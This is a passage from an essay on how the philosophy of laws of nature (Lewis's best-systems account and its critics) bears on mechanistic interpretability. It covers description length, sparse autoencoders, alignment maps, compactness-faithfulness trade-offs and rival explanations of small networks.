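It is also too large to ignore in a network. The lossy rule in the earlier worked example took 200 bits. GPT-2 small's residual stream contains 768 numbers at each position in the text, so specifying one direction in it takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. Specifying the direction that stores a variable can therefore take about thirty times as many bits as stating the rule that uses the variable.

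Wheeler's solution is to count the translation as part of the theory. A scientist with theory $T_A$ should compare it with

$$T_B + P_{B \to A},$$

which is a rival's theory together with a program that translates it into the scientist's own terms. Suppose that $T_A$ takes 5,000 bits and $T_B$ takes 3,000. If the translation takes 1,200 bits, the rival theory is 800 bits shorter, and the scientist should adopt it even by their own standards. If the translation takes 2,500 bits, the scientist should keep $T_A$. Wheeler dismisses F on the grounds that nobody can write the translation. Even if someone could, "everything is F" plus its translation would itself be a description in ordinary terms, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such description.

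### Neurons, features and weight components

Researchers describe the inside of a network using several kinds of unit. One is the neuron, a single number in the middle of an MLP, which applies the same nonlinear function to each one separately. Gauderis and colleagues note that early work often treated neurons as the basic units. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for alternatives.

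A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the one they are studying. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths.

Weight components are parts of a network's calculation rather than parts of its results. Researchers find them by writing a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. A matrix that reads from one direction and writes to another is a single component, even if it involves every neuron in a layer.

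A small example shows how the length of an explanation depends on these choices. Suppose that two neurons, $a$ and $b$, store two features:

$$\text{plural} = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \text{past tense} = \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

Whether features or neurons give the shorter description depends on the rule. A rule about plurals can be written with one feature or two neurons, but a rule about a later component that reads only neuron $a$ takes one neuron or two features, because $a$ is the sum of the two features.

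### Counting bits instead of features

Researchers usually prefer a sparse autoencoder that has few features active at once, for a given accuracy of reconstruction. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue that this is the wrong measure, and that description length should replace it. They treat the autoencoder as a code for sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, states which features are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message takes at most about

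$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}.$$

A larger vocabulary usually means that fewer features are active at once, but it takes more bits to name each of them.

The table applies this to GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength. The last row is an extreme case in which every possible text of 128 tokens has its own entry.

| Encoding | Size of vocabulary | Active at once | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
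| Raw activations | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry per text | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 1 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row because they multiply 7 by the 1,999 bits that identify the entry, but their formula adds these numbers, which gives 2,006. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way, although it has an advantage because it is lossy and recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations. A description of the raw activations doesn't have to identify entries, so it takes 7 bits for each of the 768 numbers.

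If we count only active features, the best encoding gives each text its own entry. It resembles the predicate F, because a single word describes everything and the vocabulary contains all the complexity. The table makes this encoding look better than it is, because the figures leave out the bits needed to send the decoder. Leaving them out is reasonable for the sparse autoencoder, whose decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The saving over raw activations exceeds this after about 39,000 tokens. But the decoder for one entry per text, in the last row, would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

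Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those that were equally accurate. With a large vocabulary and few active features, the features looked like whole digits memorised from the data, while with a small vocabulary and many active features, they looked like dots and fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Choosing the autoencoder with the fewest active features would have favoured the memorised digits.

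Description length can also show when a vocabulary has too many words. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder can have one entry for each, or three entries that are never active together: A alone, B alone, and both. The three-entry version always has fewer entries active on average, so it always looks simpler if we count active entries. Which version takes fewer bits to describe depends on how often A and B occur together.

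| A and B together | Entries | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of the time | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of the time | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% of the time | 3 | 0.11 | 0.598 |

The extra entry is worth having only if the combination is common. Researchers can use this test to judge an autoencoder that has learned, say, dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

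A short code can be hard to understand, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", which means that people should be able to understand each feature by itself, and that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, someone might have to study how 25,000 features interact, which would mean more than 312 million pairs.

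### Alignment maps that can match almost anything

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder can only add up fixed directions. An alignment map can be much more flexible, and then the vocabulary can do all the work of the explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that some map will make a network match any algorithm perfectly under interchange interventions, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
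- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions suggest why such a map should exist. Because every input produces different activations, a map can recover the input from them and calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have had. After a swap, the map has to output activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In the network that adds three numbers, one map would make location $L$ appear to hold $x + y$ and another would make it appear to hold $y + z$, so swaps such as the one with (4, 9, 5) could no longer distinguish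 between the two.

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so the paper also includes experiments. In one, a network received two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether the pairs were of the same kind, either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the evidence that the network computes each pair's equality separately weakened sharply by the third layer, which might suggest that it had combined the two results by then. With non-linear maps, the network matched this description almost perfectly at every layer, so the results no longer suggested that.

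The other main experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the model can do the task. The researchers measured accuracy on examples they had not used to train the maps, so testing on new data would not have exposed the problem.

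Even so, flexible maps did not make every algorithm fit the network in practice. The paper tested an algorithm that copies the first input to an internal variable. On a task with two possible answers, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was still too small.

The most useful result is that simpler maps became accurate only later in training. The largest Pythia model in the study, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned when the map is complicated, though it may be good evidence when the map is simple.

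That is why the map's length has to count:

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{map}) + L(\text{exceptions}).$$

If the map does the algorithm's work, the second term should reflect that. But counting the map's length is not a complete solution, because its length per case, like a rule's, becomes negligible over enough cases. Researchers can also try the same kind of map on an untrained network as a control. If it does equally well there, its success is not evidence about training. The paper points out that researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small networks trained to read information out of activations. They never agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy, a question that no measure of length can fully settle.

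### The cost of understanding the parts

Gauderis and colleagues separate two costs that a single measure of length can confuse. Their compositional description length is

$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}.$$

The representation cost, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to describe each part of the network and how the parts connect. The interpretation cost, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. The representation cost depends only on the network and how researchers divide it up, while the interpretation cost differs from one reader to another. Their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

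Dividing a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it saves more bits on representation than it adds to interpretation. If the new units save 500 bits of representation but take 700 more bits to interpret, the explanation is 200 bits longer. This could happen if a linear map could read the old units but the new ones require a non-linear map.

Nobody knows how to measure directly how hard a given division of the network is to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of parts people usually find easy to understand, such as sparse ones. If divisions that are easier to interpret always get shorter descriptions, then any division that shortens the representation also improves the explanation. This brings back something like natural properties, since the code favors some divisions from the outset. But the preference comes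 from what people find intelligible, which is closer to Loewer's view than to Lewis's.

### Are neurons a privileged vocabulary?

A network's structure may favor a particular vocabulary. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so neurons have a special role in the calculation that arbitrary directions lack. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses the term "privileged bases hypothesis" for the idea that networks store information in individual neurons, and notes that most of the evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

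In some networks, unusually large activations line up with individual neurons instead of arbitrary directions. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy showed that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information.

If neurons are the right units, the alignment map takes very few bits to specify. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so naming one takes about 15 bits, or 16 if positive and negative activations count separately, while an arbitrary direction takes thousands. Restricting the map to neurons also makes it much harder to match a network to any algorithm one chooses.

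However, a few meaningful neurons do not show that most are. Even if every neuron had one intelligible job, an explanation could still be long, because a behaviour could involve hundreds of neurons where a single feature or weight component would be enough. The residual stream also has no counterpart to an MLP's neurons, because nothing applies a nonlinear function to each of its numbers separately.

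The experiments with pairs of equal and unequal inputs provide some evidence on the other side, because maps restricted to individual neurons generally gave the worst match. That network had only 16 neurons in each layer, so its variables may have had to share neurons in a way that those in a large language model do not.

To show that neurons are the best vocabulary for explaining behaviour, researchers would have to explain the same behaviours separately in terms of neurons, features and weight components, with equal faithfulness, and compare how many bits each explanation takes, including any dictionary or map it needs. Neurons would start with an advantage because they are already part of the network, but someone would still have to work out what each one does.

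## Who decides how much faithfulness a gain in compactness is worth?

Two teams can agree on the units, the ablation and the way of counting bits, and still disagree about how many extra bits are worth adding to remove one percentage point of error. That rate sets the balance between compactness and faithfulness, so changing it can change which explanation comes out best. Lewis's account of laws has the same gap, since he never stated how much simplicity a given gain in strength is worth.

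### Ratbag idealism

Lewis worried about an opponent he called the ratbag idealist ("ratbag" is Australian slang for a crank). If the laws of nature are whatever the best system contains, and human standards settle which system is best, then people could apparently change the laws by changing how they think. Likewise, if the best explanation of a network states how it works, a team would change how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John" just by coming to prefer shorter explanations, which is just as odd.

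Lewis's first answer, quoted in Friend (2022), *The Humean pragmatic turn and the case for revisionary best systems accounts*, was that a linear function is simpler than one with a fourth power in it, however people happen to think. He admitted that some exchange rates between aspects of simplicity might be psychological, but "not just anything goes". He also hoped that one system would win on any reasonable balance. In a passage that Meyer quotes, he wrote that "if nature is kind then the best system will be robustly best", in which case people's tastes would make no difference to the laws. Meyer complains that leaving the standards open also shields the account from counterexamples, because a defender can always choose standards afterwards that agree with whatever scientists have concluded.

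One way to settle the matter is to fix the standard by definition. In *Lite Best Systems Theories*, Sider considers defining a law as a member of the system that ranks best by the measure physics departments on Earth used in 2023. This makes the laws depend on those departments, so the laws could have been different if the departments had used another measure. A more careful version uses the departments only to pick out a measure, names it $M$, and defines laws by $M$ itself. The laws would then have been the same even if physicists had preferred another measure. Lewis thought this "doesn't make the problem go away, it only makes it harder to state". According to Sider, the problem remains because people could just as well have given the name $M$ to a different measure, and some true statements about what is a law would then have been false.

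Interpretability researchers could likewise define explaining a behaviour as recovering at least 85% of performance, the threshold Hanna and colleagues used when looking for circuits. A circuit that recovered 87% would then count as an explanation, whatever anyone later thought of it. But a second field that had settled on 90% would disagree, and neither field would be wrong about anything in the network.

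### Do scientists make this trade at all?

Lewis said he took his standards from scientific practice, so it matters whether scientists give up strength for simplicity. Linnemann and Michels recount two arguments that they don't in *Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off* (2025). John Roberts compared a theory consisting of Kepler's laws with one that adds the position of every planet throughout history. Scientists might ask whether they have enough evidence for the longer theory, but Roberts thinks they never reject it for being too long. James Woodward argued that simplicity matters only once a theory is strong enough, and cited Einstein, who wanted the fewest and simplest elements "without having to surrender the adequate representation of a single datum of experience".

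Ned Hall's objection is about the kind of strength physicists want. He imagined a "phony constant", a single number made by interleaving the digits of every particle's position, mass and charge at one instant. Together with deterministic laws, that number would fix the whole history of the universe. It would add a great deal of strength with only one extra axiom, yet no physicist would regard it as a law, because physicists prefer laws that leave the starting conditions open.

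Friend describes an example from Woodward of a world where an exact function $F$ relates two quantities but is too complex for anyone to use. A much simpler function $G$ relates a summary of one quantity to a summary of the other. A balance that gives simplicity enough weight would make $G$ the law, although Woodward thinks $F$ has the better claim. A trained network is a world of this kind, with the weights as $F$ and the circuit as $G$. If Woodward is right, the circuit is not the fundamental account of the network, but it could still be the best explanation for someone who cannot use $F$.

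Friend replies that physicists do give up strength. Some extremely long function might describe the outcome of every quantum measurement, but on several popular interpretations of quantum mechanics, physicists settle for laws that only give chances. *Sacrificing strength in the best systems account* gives a different reply: scientists can only systematise what they have experienced, whereas the best system has to cover the entire world, so their practice is poor evidence about how the best system should be chosen.

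In interpretability the factual dispute hardly arises, because researchers accept some loss of faithfulness in nearly every paper on circuits. Many follow Einstein's order, first setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Linnemann and Michels argue that such a minimum is compatible with a trade-off, because it can express a very strong preference for one virtue over the other.

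Woodward also asked what the trade is for. Statisticians penalise complicated curves because such curves fit the noise in the data and so predict new data badly. A best system already covers all the data, so this reason for preferring simplicity does not apply. Linnemann and Michels answer that real data contain errors, and that a law should also hold in parts of the world considered separately. The point about errors does not help with a network, because a researcher can read its activations without measurement error. The reason for wanting a short explanation has to come from the people who will use it.

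### Laws for limited agents

Several philosophers now accept that the standards depend on us and argue that they should. Hall pointed out that someone who believes laws govern the world has an obvious reason to look for them, but a Humean, who thinks laws are only patterns, does not. The Humean's most likely reason is that knowing the laws is useful.

In *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, Dorst imagines someone lost in a maze. A stranger offers to sell them the total number of left and right turns on the way out, or directions based on the far side of the maze, the distance from its centre, or what is visible from each junction. Only the last would help someone inside. The total might still be the most efficient summary for someone looking down on the whole maze, and Dorst thinks Lewis's best system is that kind of summary.

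Dorst's alternative is the system of laws with the greatest predictive usefulness for creatures like us. Its laws should be informative about how things change and apply to many kinds of physical system. People should be able to apply them knowing only a system's present state and its surroundings. The laws should also be simple and work the same way at every place, time and orientation. If Newton's second law were $F = mna$, with $n$ the number of particles in the universe, nobody could apply it. Dorst also excludes properties that people can't detect in time, such as an atom's being about to decay in four minutes. An explanation of a network has the same defect if people have to run the network and see its answer before they can apply the explanation.

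Jaag and Loew, in *Making best systems best for us*, start from the user's limits. Any embodied agent has incomplete and slightly inaccurate information, can store and process only so much, and has other things to do. Useful laws therefore have to work even when their inputs contain errors. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider predict collisions well using models that leave out many outside influences. The phony constant fails this test. Someone who knew its first thousand digits might know only the first digit of the mass of each of a thousand particles. A rough value for the strength of gravity, by contrast, gives roughly the right force between any two bodies.

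They reply to the ratbag idealist that nobody chooses these limits and that every agent we know of shares them. A law's claims about particles are also true or false regardless of us. Our limits only help determine which truths count as laws. Future technology will extend human abilities, but some limits will remain.

Blanchard, in *Best-System Laws, Explanation, and Unification*, objects that fundamental physicists do not act as though they want user-friendly laws. They want a theory that covers everything, and they deny that a highly accurate theory is fundamental if it breaks down at some energies. Adding the second law of thermodynamics to classical mechanics as an extra fundamental law would make it far easier to predict that a cup of coffee will cool, and would hardly lengthen the theory, but physicists don't add it. Friend objects more generally that usefulness may be a feature of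 the laws we have without being what makes them laws. If simple, strong systems tend to be useful, Lewis's original standards already explain why our laws are useful.

Blanchard's criticism has little force against circuits. He grants that special sciences such as biology often give up a little accuracy for a large gain in ease of use, and a rule about a network resembles a generalisation in one of those sciences. Friend's objection applies more directly. A circuit could be useful for editing a network because it correctly identifies the parts at work. Its usefulness would then be evidence that the explanation is right rather than what makes it right.

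### When one explanation wins at almost any rate

Lewis's hope that nature is kind becomes something researchers can check once they have a frontier. Let $L$ be the length of an explanation in bits, $E$ its error in percentage points, and $\lambda$ the number of bits that someone is willing to spend to remove one point of error. The best explanation is the one that minimises

$$L + \lambda E.$$

The earlier worked example had a 200-bit rule that is wrong 2% of the time and an exact 1,500-bit rule. We can add a third rule that takes only 50 bits but is wrong 40% of the time.

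| Explanation | Length | Error | Best when one point of error is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 50 bits | 40% | Less than about 4 bits |
| Lossy rule | 200 bits | 2% | About 4 to 650 bits |
| Exact rule | 1,500 bits | 0% | More than 650 bits |

The lossy rule is the best choice for two teams even if one values faithfulness 100 times as highly as the other, provided both rates fall in the rule's range. A graph of error against length bends sharply at this rule, at 200 bits. Each extra bit removes about a quarter of a point of error before the bend and about 0.0015 of a point after it. The ratio of these two figures, about 165, is also the ratio between the highest and lowest rates at which the rule is the best choice.

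Now suppose that doubling the length always halves the error, so that explanations of 50, 100, 200 and 400 bits have errors of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The 200-bit explanation is best only when removing a percentage point of error is worth between 10 and 40 extra bits. If there were an explanation of every length in between, each would be best at exactly one rate of bits per point. The frontier would have no sharp bend, and the choice would depend entirely on how much the researcher cared about errors.

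Linnemann and Michels found bends in work on symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for formulas that fit a table of data. Udrescu and colleagues used it in 2020 to look for formulas for kinetic energy, the energy of a moving body. The frontier had two sharp bends. One was at the school formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is mass and $v$ is speed. The other was at the formula from relativity,

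$$mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} - 1\right),$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Both are formulas that physicists use. Linnemann and Michels conclude that the search for a single best system was a mistake, and that laws may lie wherever a slightly simpler formula would be drastically less accurate. They add that what counts as too great a loss depends on the context. At a tenth of the speed of light the school formula is only about 0.75% too low, which matters to some users and not to others.

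A bend also depends on which proofs researchers have found. Of the brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs that Gross and colleagues constructed, the cubic one is the best choice at any rate from about 1.3 million to 30 trillion operations per percentage point. But they wrote 102 strategies, and another proof between two of these three could narrow that range. A different measure of length could also flatten the bend. If the bend remains under several measures and after a thorough search, that is good evidence that the choice of balance is harmless. Without such a bend, researchers need some other reason to prefer one rate to another.

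### When the balance has to come from a purpose

The purpose of an explanation can determine how much faithfulness to give up for compactness, because it determines how serious each error is and how long an explanation the user can manage. It also determines which kind of faithfulness to measure.

Someone who wants to predict typical outputs can treat all errors alike and average over ordinary inputs. A 200-bit rule that is wrong 2% of the time may be good enough, but it has to improve on a simple guess. If the network answers yes 97% of the time, "always yes" is wrong only 3% of the time, so the rule uses nearly all its 200 bits to reduce the error by one percentage point.

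An engineer who wants to edit a behaviour needs an explanation that stays faithful when parts of the network are changed. Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit was accurate on average but left out the backup name movers. An engineer who relied on it might remove the three regular name movers and expect the preference for the right name to disappear, but the backup heads would preserve it. The engineer could tolerate errors of 10 or 20% in the size of each head's effect, but not the omission of a second route to the same answer. To edit safely, the engineer also needs to know what else the edited parts do, which a circuit for one behaviour usually doesn't cover.

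Average accuracy is nearly useless for ruling out rare failures. Suppose a network does something dangerous on 10 inputs in a million. The rule "it never does this" takes a few words and is right 99.999% of the time, but it misses all 10 dangerous inputs. Another rule flags 50,000 inputs as possibly dangerous, including all 10 that are. It is wrong about 49,990 inputs, so it is only about 95% accurate, but an engineer can use it to block or inspect everything it flags. An engineer trying to rule out rare failures can accept many false alarms but no misses. Compact proofs are one-sided in the same way, since their bounds can only be too low.

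Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that explanations depend on purposes. They reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that divide the same thing up differently. On their view, one way of dividing a network may be better for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. Their example is feature splitting, in which researchers find finer or coarser features depending on how they set up a sparse autoencoder. This is to be expected if different levels of detail suit different tasks, though it looks like a failure to anyone searching for the network's real features.

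Explanations can still fail under this kind of pluralism. Once someone has stated the purpose, the tolerable error and the test, the network's behaviour determines whether an explanation passes. But a researcher whose circuit turns out to be useless for editing could claim afterwards that it was only meant for prediction, which is the danger Meyer sees in Lewis's account. Stating the purpose and the tolerable error before measuring prevents this, as choosing a hypothesis in advance does in a medical trial.

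The choice is harder for a researcher who has no task in mind and simply wants to understand the network. Williams and colleagues include causal understanding among the aims that explanations should serve, along with prediction and intervention. But wanting to understand a network does not determine how much error to accept. Such a researcher can look for a sharp bend in the frontier, or report several explanations along it with the error of each.

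### Is any balance acceptable for a very large model?

Some critics think that no trade-off between compactness and faithfulness is worth choosing for the largest models. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is less than a billionth of the size. They argue that if such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar point in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

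Their second argument is that a short explanation leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule gets right. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think the risks often lie there. They also point to the field's record up to May 2025. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they identified performed worse when the format of the question changed slightly. The company later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

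The argument from size is strong against an exact account of a whole model but, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, it does not apply to an account of one behaviour. A lossy explanation also does not imply that engineers could shrink the model without harm, because a smaller model built from the explanation would repeat the explanation's mistakes. Hinton's remark is about rules that would replace a network, and a rule can be much too inaccurate to replace a network but still predict what the network will usually do.

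The one-paragraph limit is also open to question. An engineer can consult a long explanation a few pages at a time, as a doctor consults a reference book, and a computer can search or check one too long for anyone to read. Jaag and Loew's view suggests that the best explanation depends on its user's limits, so an automatic monitor might do best with one millions of times longer than a paragraph. Even that explanation would improve on the weights only if it were much shorter or easier to use.

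The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation with a small average error can still be inaccurate there. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. But a single pattern for honesty is also a very short summary of a very large model, and it can miss unusual cases too. Williams and colleagues reject the related charge that mechanistic research is reductionist, because a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones.

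Both approaches therefore need a way to test for rare failures without relying on averages. A rule that flags every dangerous input would pass such a test even if it also flagged many safe ones, but someone has to show that it misses none. Compact proofs can do this for tiny networks, though nobody has yet made them practical for a large language model.

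## What if several compact explanations fit equally well?

Even when researchers agree on the test, the units and the balance, two different explanations can be equally good. In *Counterfactuals*, Lewis counted a generalisation as a law only if it belongs to every system tied for best, so anything the tied systems disagree about is not a law. By 1994 he was less sure. He conceded that if rival systems disagreed and were almost level, the theorems of the narrow winner would hardly deserve to be called laws. He saw no evidence that nature is like that and did not pursue the problem further.

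Researchers can list every candidate explanation of a small enough network and count how many fit equally well, which nobody can do for the systems that might describe a universe.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The networks computed exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, the network uses to compute its answer, and which neurons perform them.

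Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways. Some find a circuit first, then work out what each of its neurons computes. Others start with an algorithm and search for an alignment map that passes interchange intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues tried both on the same network and accepted only explanations with perfect scores.

| Starting point | What they searched | What passed |
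|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Every circuit in the network | 85 circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each |
| Algorithm | Every group of neurons, for two algorithms | 159 alignment maps, some for each algorithm |

That makes 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Most are incompatible, meaning they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

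Larger networks had more explanations that fit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four operations. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

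Two interpretations that the paper lists for another XOR network show how the numbers get so large. Both agree about the two neurons just before the output, here called $p$ and $q$:

| Inputs | $p$ | $q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output neuron computes "not $p$" on one interpretation and "$q$ and not $p$" on the other. Both give the right output in every row, and they disagree only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher could produce that combination by copying $p$ from a run on 0 and 1, and $q$ from a run on 1 and 1. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1 and the second an output of 0. So some explanations fit equally well only because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. The 159 alignment maps had passed tests by intervention, but those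 tests changed one variable of the algorithm at a time.

Someone who only wants to predict the network's ordinary outputs can use either interpretation, and Méloux and colleagues accept that ties may not matter for such purposes. They doubt that a preference for small circuits would settle the cases where ties do matter, and ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. A follower of Lewis could say yes, but a difference of one node is far from the clear victory Lewis hoped for, and a slightly different measure of size could reverse the order.

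### When simplicity cannot break the tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which no measure of simplicity could help. It is a small version of the case that the completeness criterion guards against, a network with two identical sub-circuits. Two internal nodes copy the input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either copy is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

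With everything else set to 0, the circuit containing only $A$ always gives the network's output, as does the circuit containing only $B$, and no smaller circuit does. Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so any measure that depends only on the network's structure must score the two circuits equally, whether it counts nodes or bits. Only the labels $A$ and $B$ could be used to choose between them.

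Lewis's rule for ties works poorly here. The two smallest circuits share no internal node, so the only thing they have in common is that the output equals the input, which anyone could see without looking inside the network.

A better experiment is to set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0 because it leaves $A$ out. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the other small circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every test, but a rule that always chose the smallest circuit would already have discarded it.

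The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. The first is that researchers allow so many kinds of explanation that several are bound to fit, as happens with very flexible alignment maps. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds, for example by preferring simpler ones. The second is that several parts of the network are each enough to produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to intervene more. As long as some candidate fits the network exactly, a new intervention can only remove candidates from the set of exact fits. In a large network, though, a backup route may matter only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

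### Explanations as statistical estimates

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Many interpretability methods produce similar false positives when they find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

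*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which someone infers from limited data and should report along with its uncertainty. Researchers would first state which questions about the network they want answered, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation $e$ is the one that minimises

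$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q),$$

where $D$ is the size of the error. If several explanations share the lowest value, the researchers should report all of them. Before anyone intervenes on $A$ and $B$, for example, the right report is that either node would be enough to explain the data.

Other methods also need the control that alignment maps need, which is a run on networks with random weights. If researchers try $n$ such networks and $k$ of them score at least as well as the real one, the probability of a result this good by chance is estimated as

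$$\frac{1 + k}{1 + n}.$$

If 20 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, the p-value is about 0.21, too high to rule out chance. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomised copies of BERT.

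This changes what researchers may claim when several explanations beat the random networks, but it doesn't provide a way to choose among them. A team could still pick its questions and candidate explanations to favour the one it prefers, so the paper recommends that teams state those choices.

### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

In the examples so far, one group of researchers found all the competing explanations. But the best-known dispute began when two teams studied the same kind of network and described different algorithms.

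The task is equivalent to combining two shuffles of five cards. A shuffle specifies where the card in each position goes, and there are 120 possible shuffles. Doing one shuffle and then another always has the same result as some single shuffle, and the network has to identify that shuffle when given the two. (Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group, and call combining them multiplication.) Each neuron in the network's single hidden layer gets one number from the first shuffle and one from the second, adds them, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. The network then uses these outputs to score the 120 possible answers.

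Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Every shuffle has a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of their combination. On this account the network

1. looks up the matrices of the two shuffles,
2. multiplies them, and
3. for each possible answer, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

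The last step works because the sum of the diagonal depends on how many cards end where they started. In the most obvious version, with five rows and five columns, the sum equals that number. Undoing the right answer puts all five cards back, for a total of 5, while undoing a wrong answer leaves at most three in place. The network Chughtai and colleagues studied uses a version with four rows and four columns, in which every total is one lower. It also uses a single number that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

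There was good evidence for this. These two ingredients accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 logits. When the researchers kept only that part of the logits, the loss fell by 70%, which made the rest look like noise.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same network design and reached what they called "completely different conclusions". They noticed that a neuron gets only a few different numbers from all 120 shuffles. Suppose a neuron helps compute whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some position $i$, and the second moves the card in some position $j$ to position 1. The card from position 5 ends up in position 1 only if $i = j$.

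| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the first shuffle if $i$ is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from the second shuffle if $j$ is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

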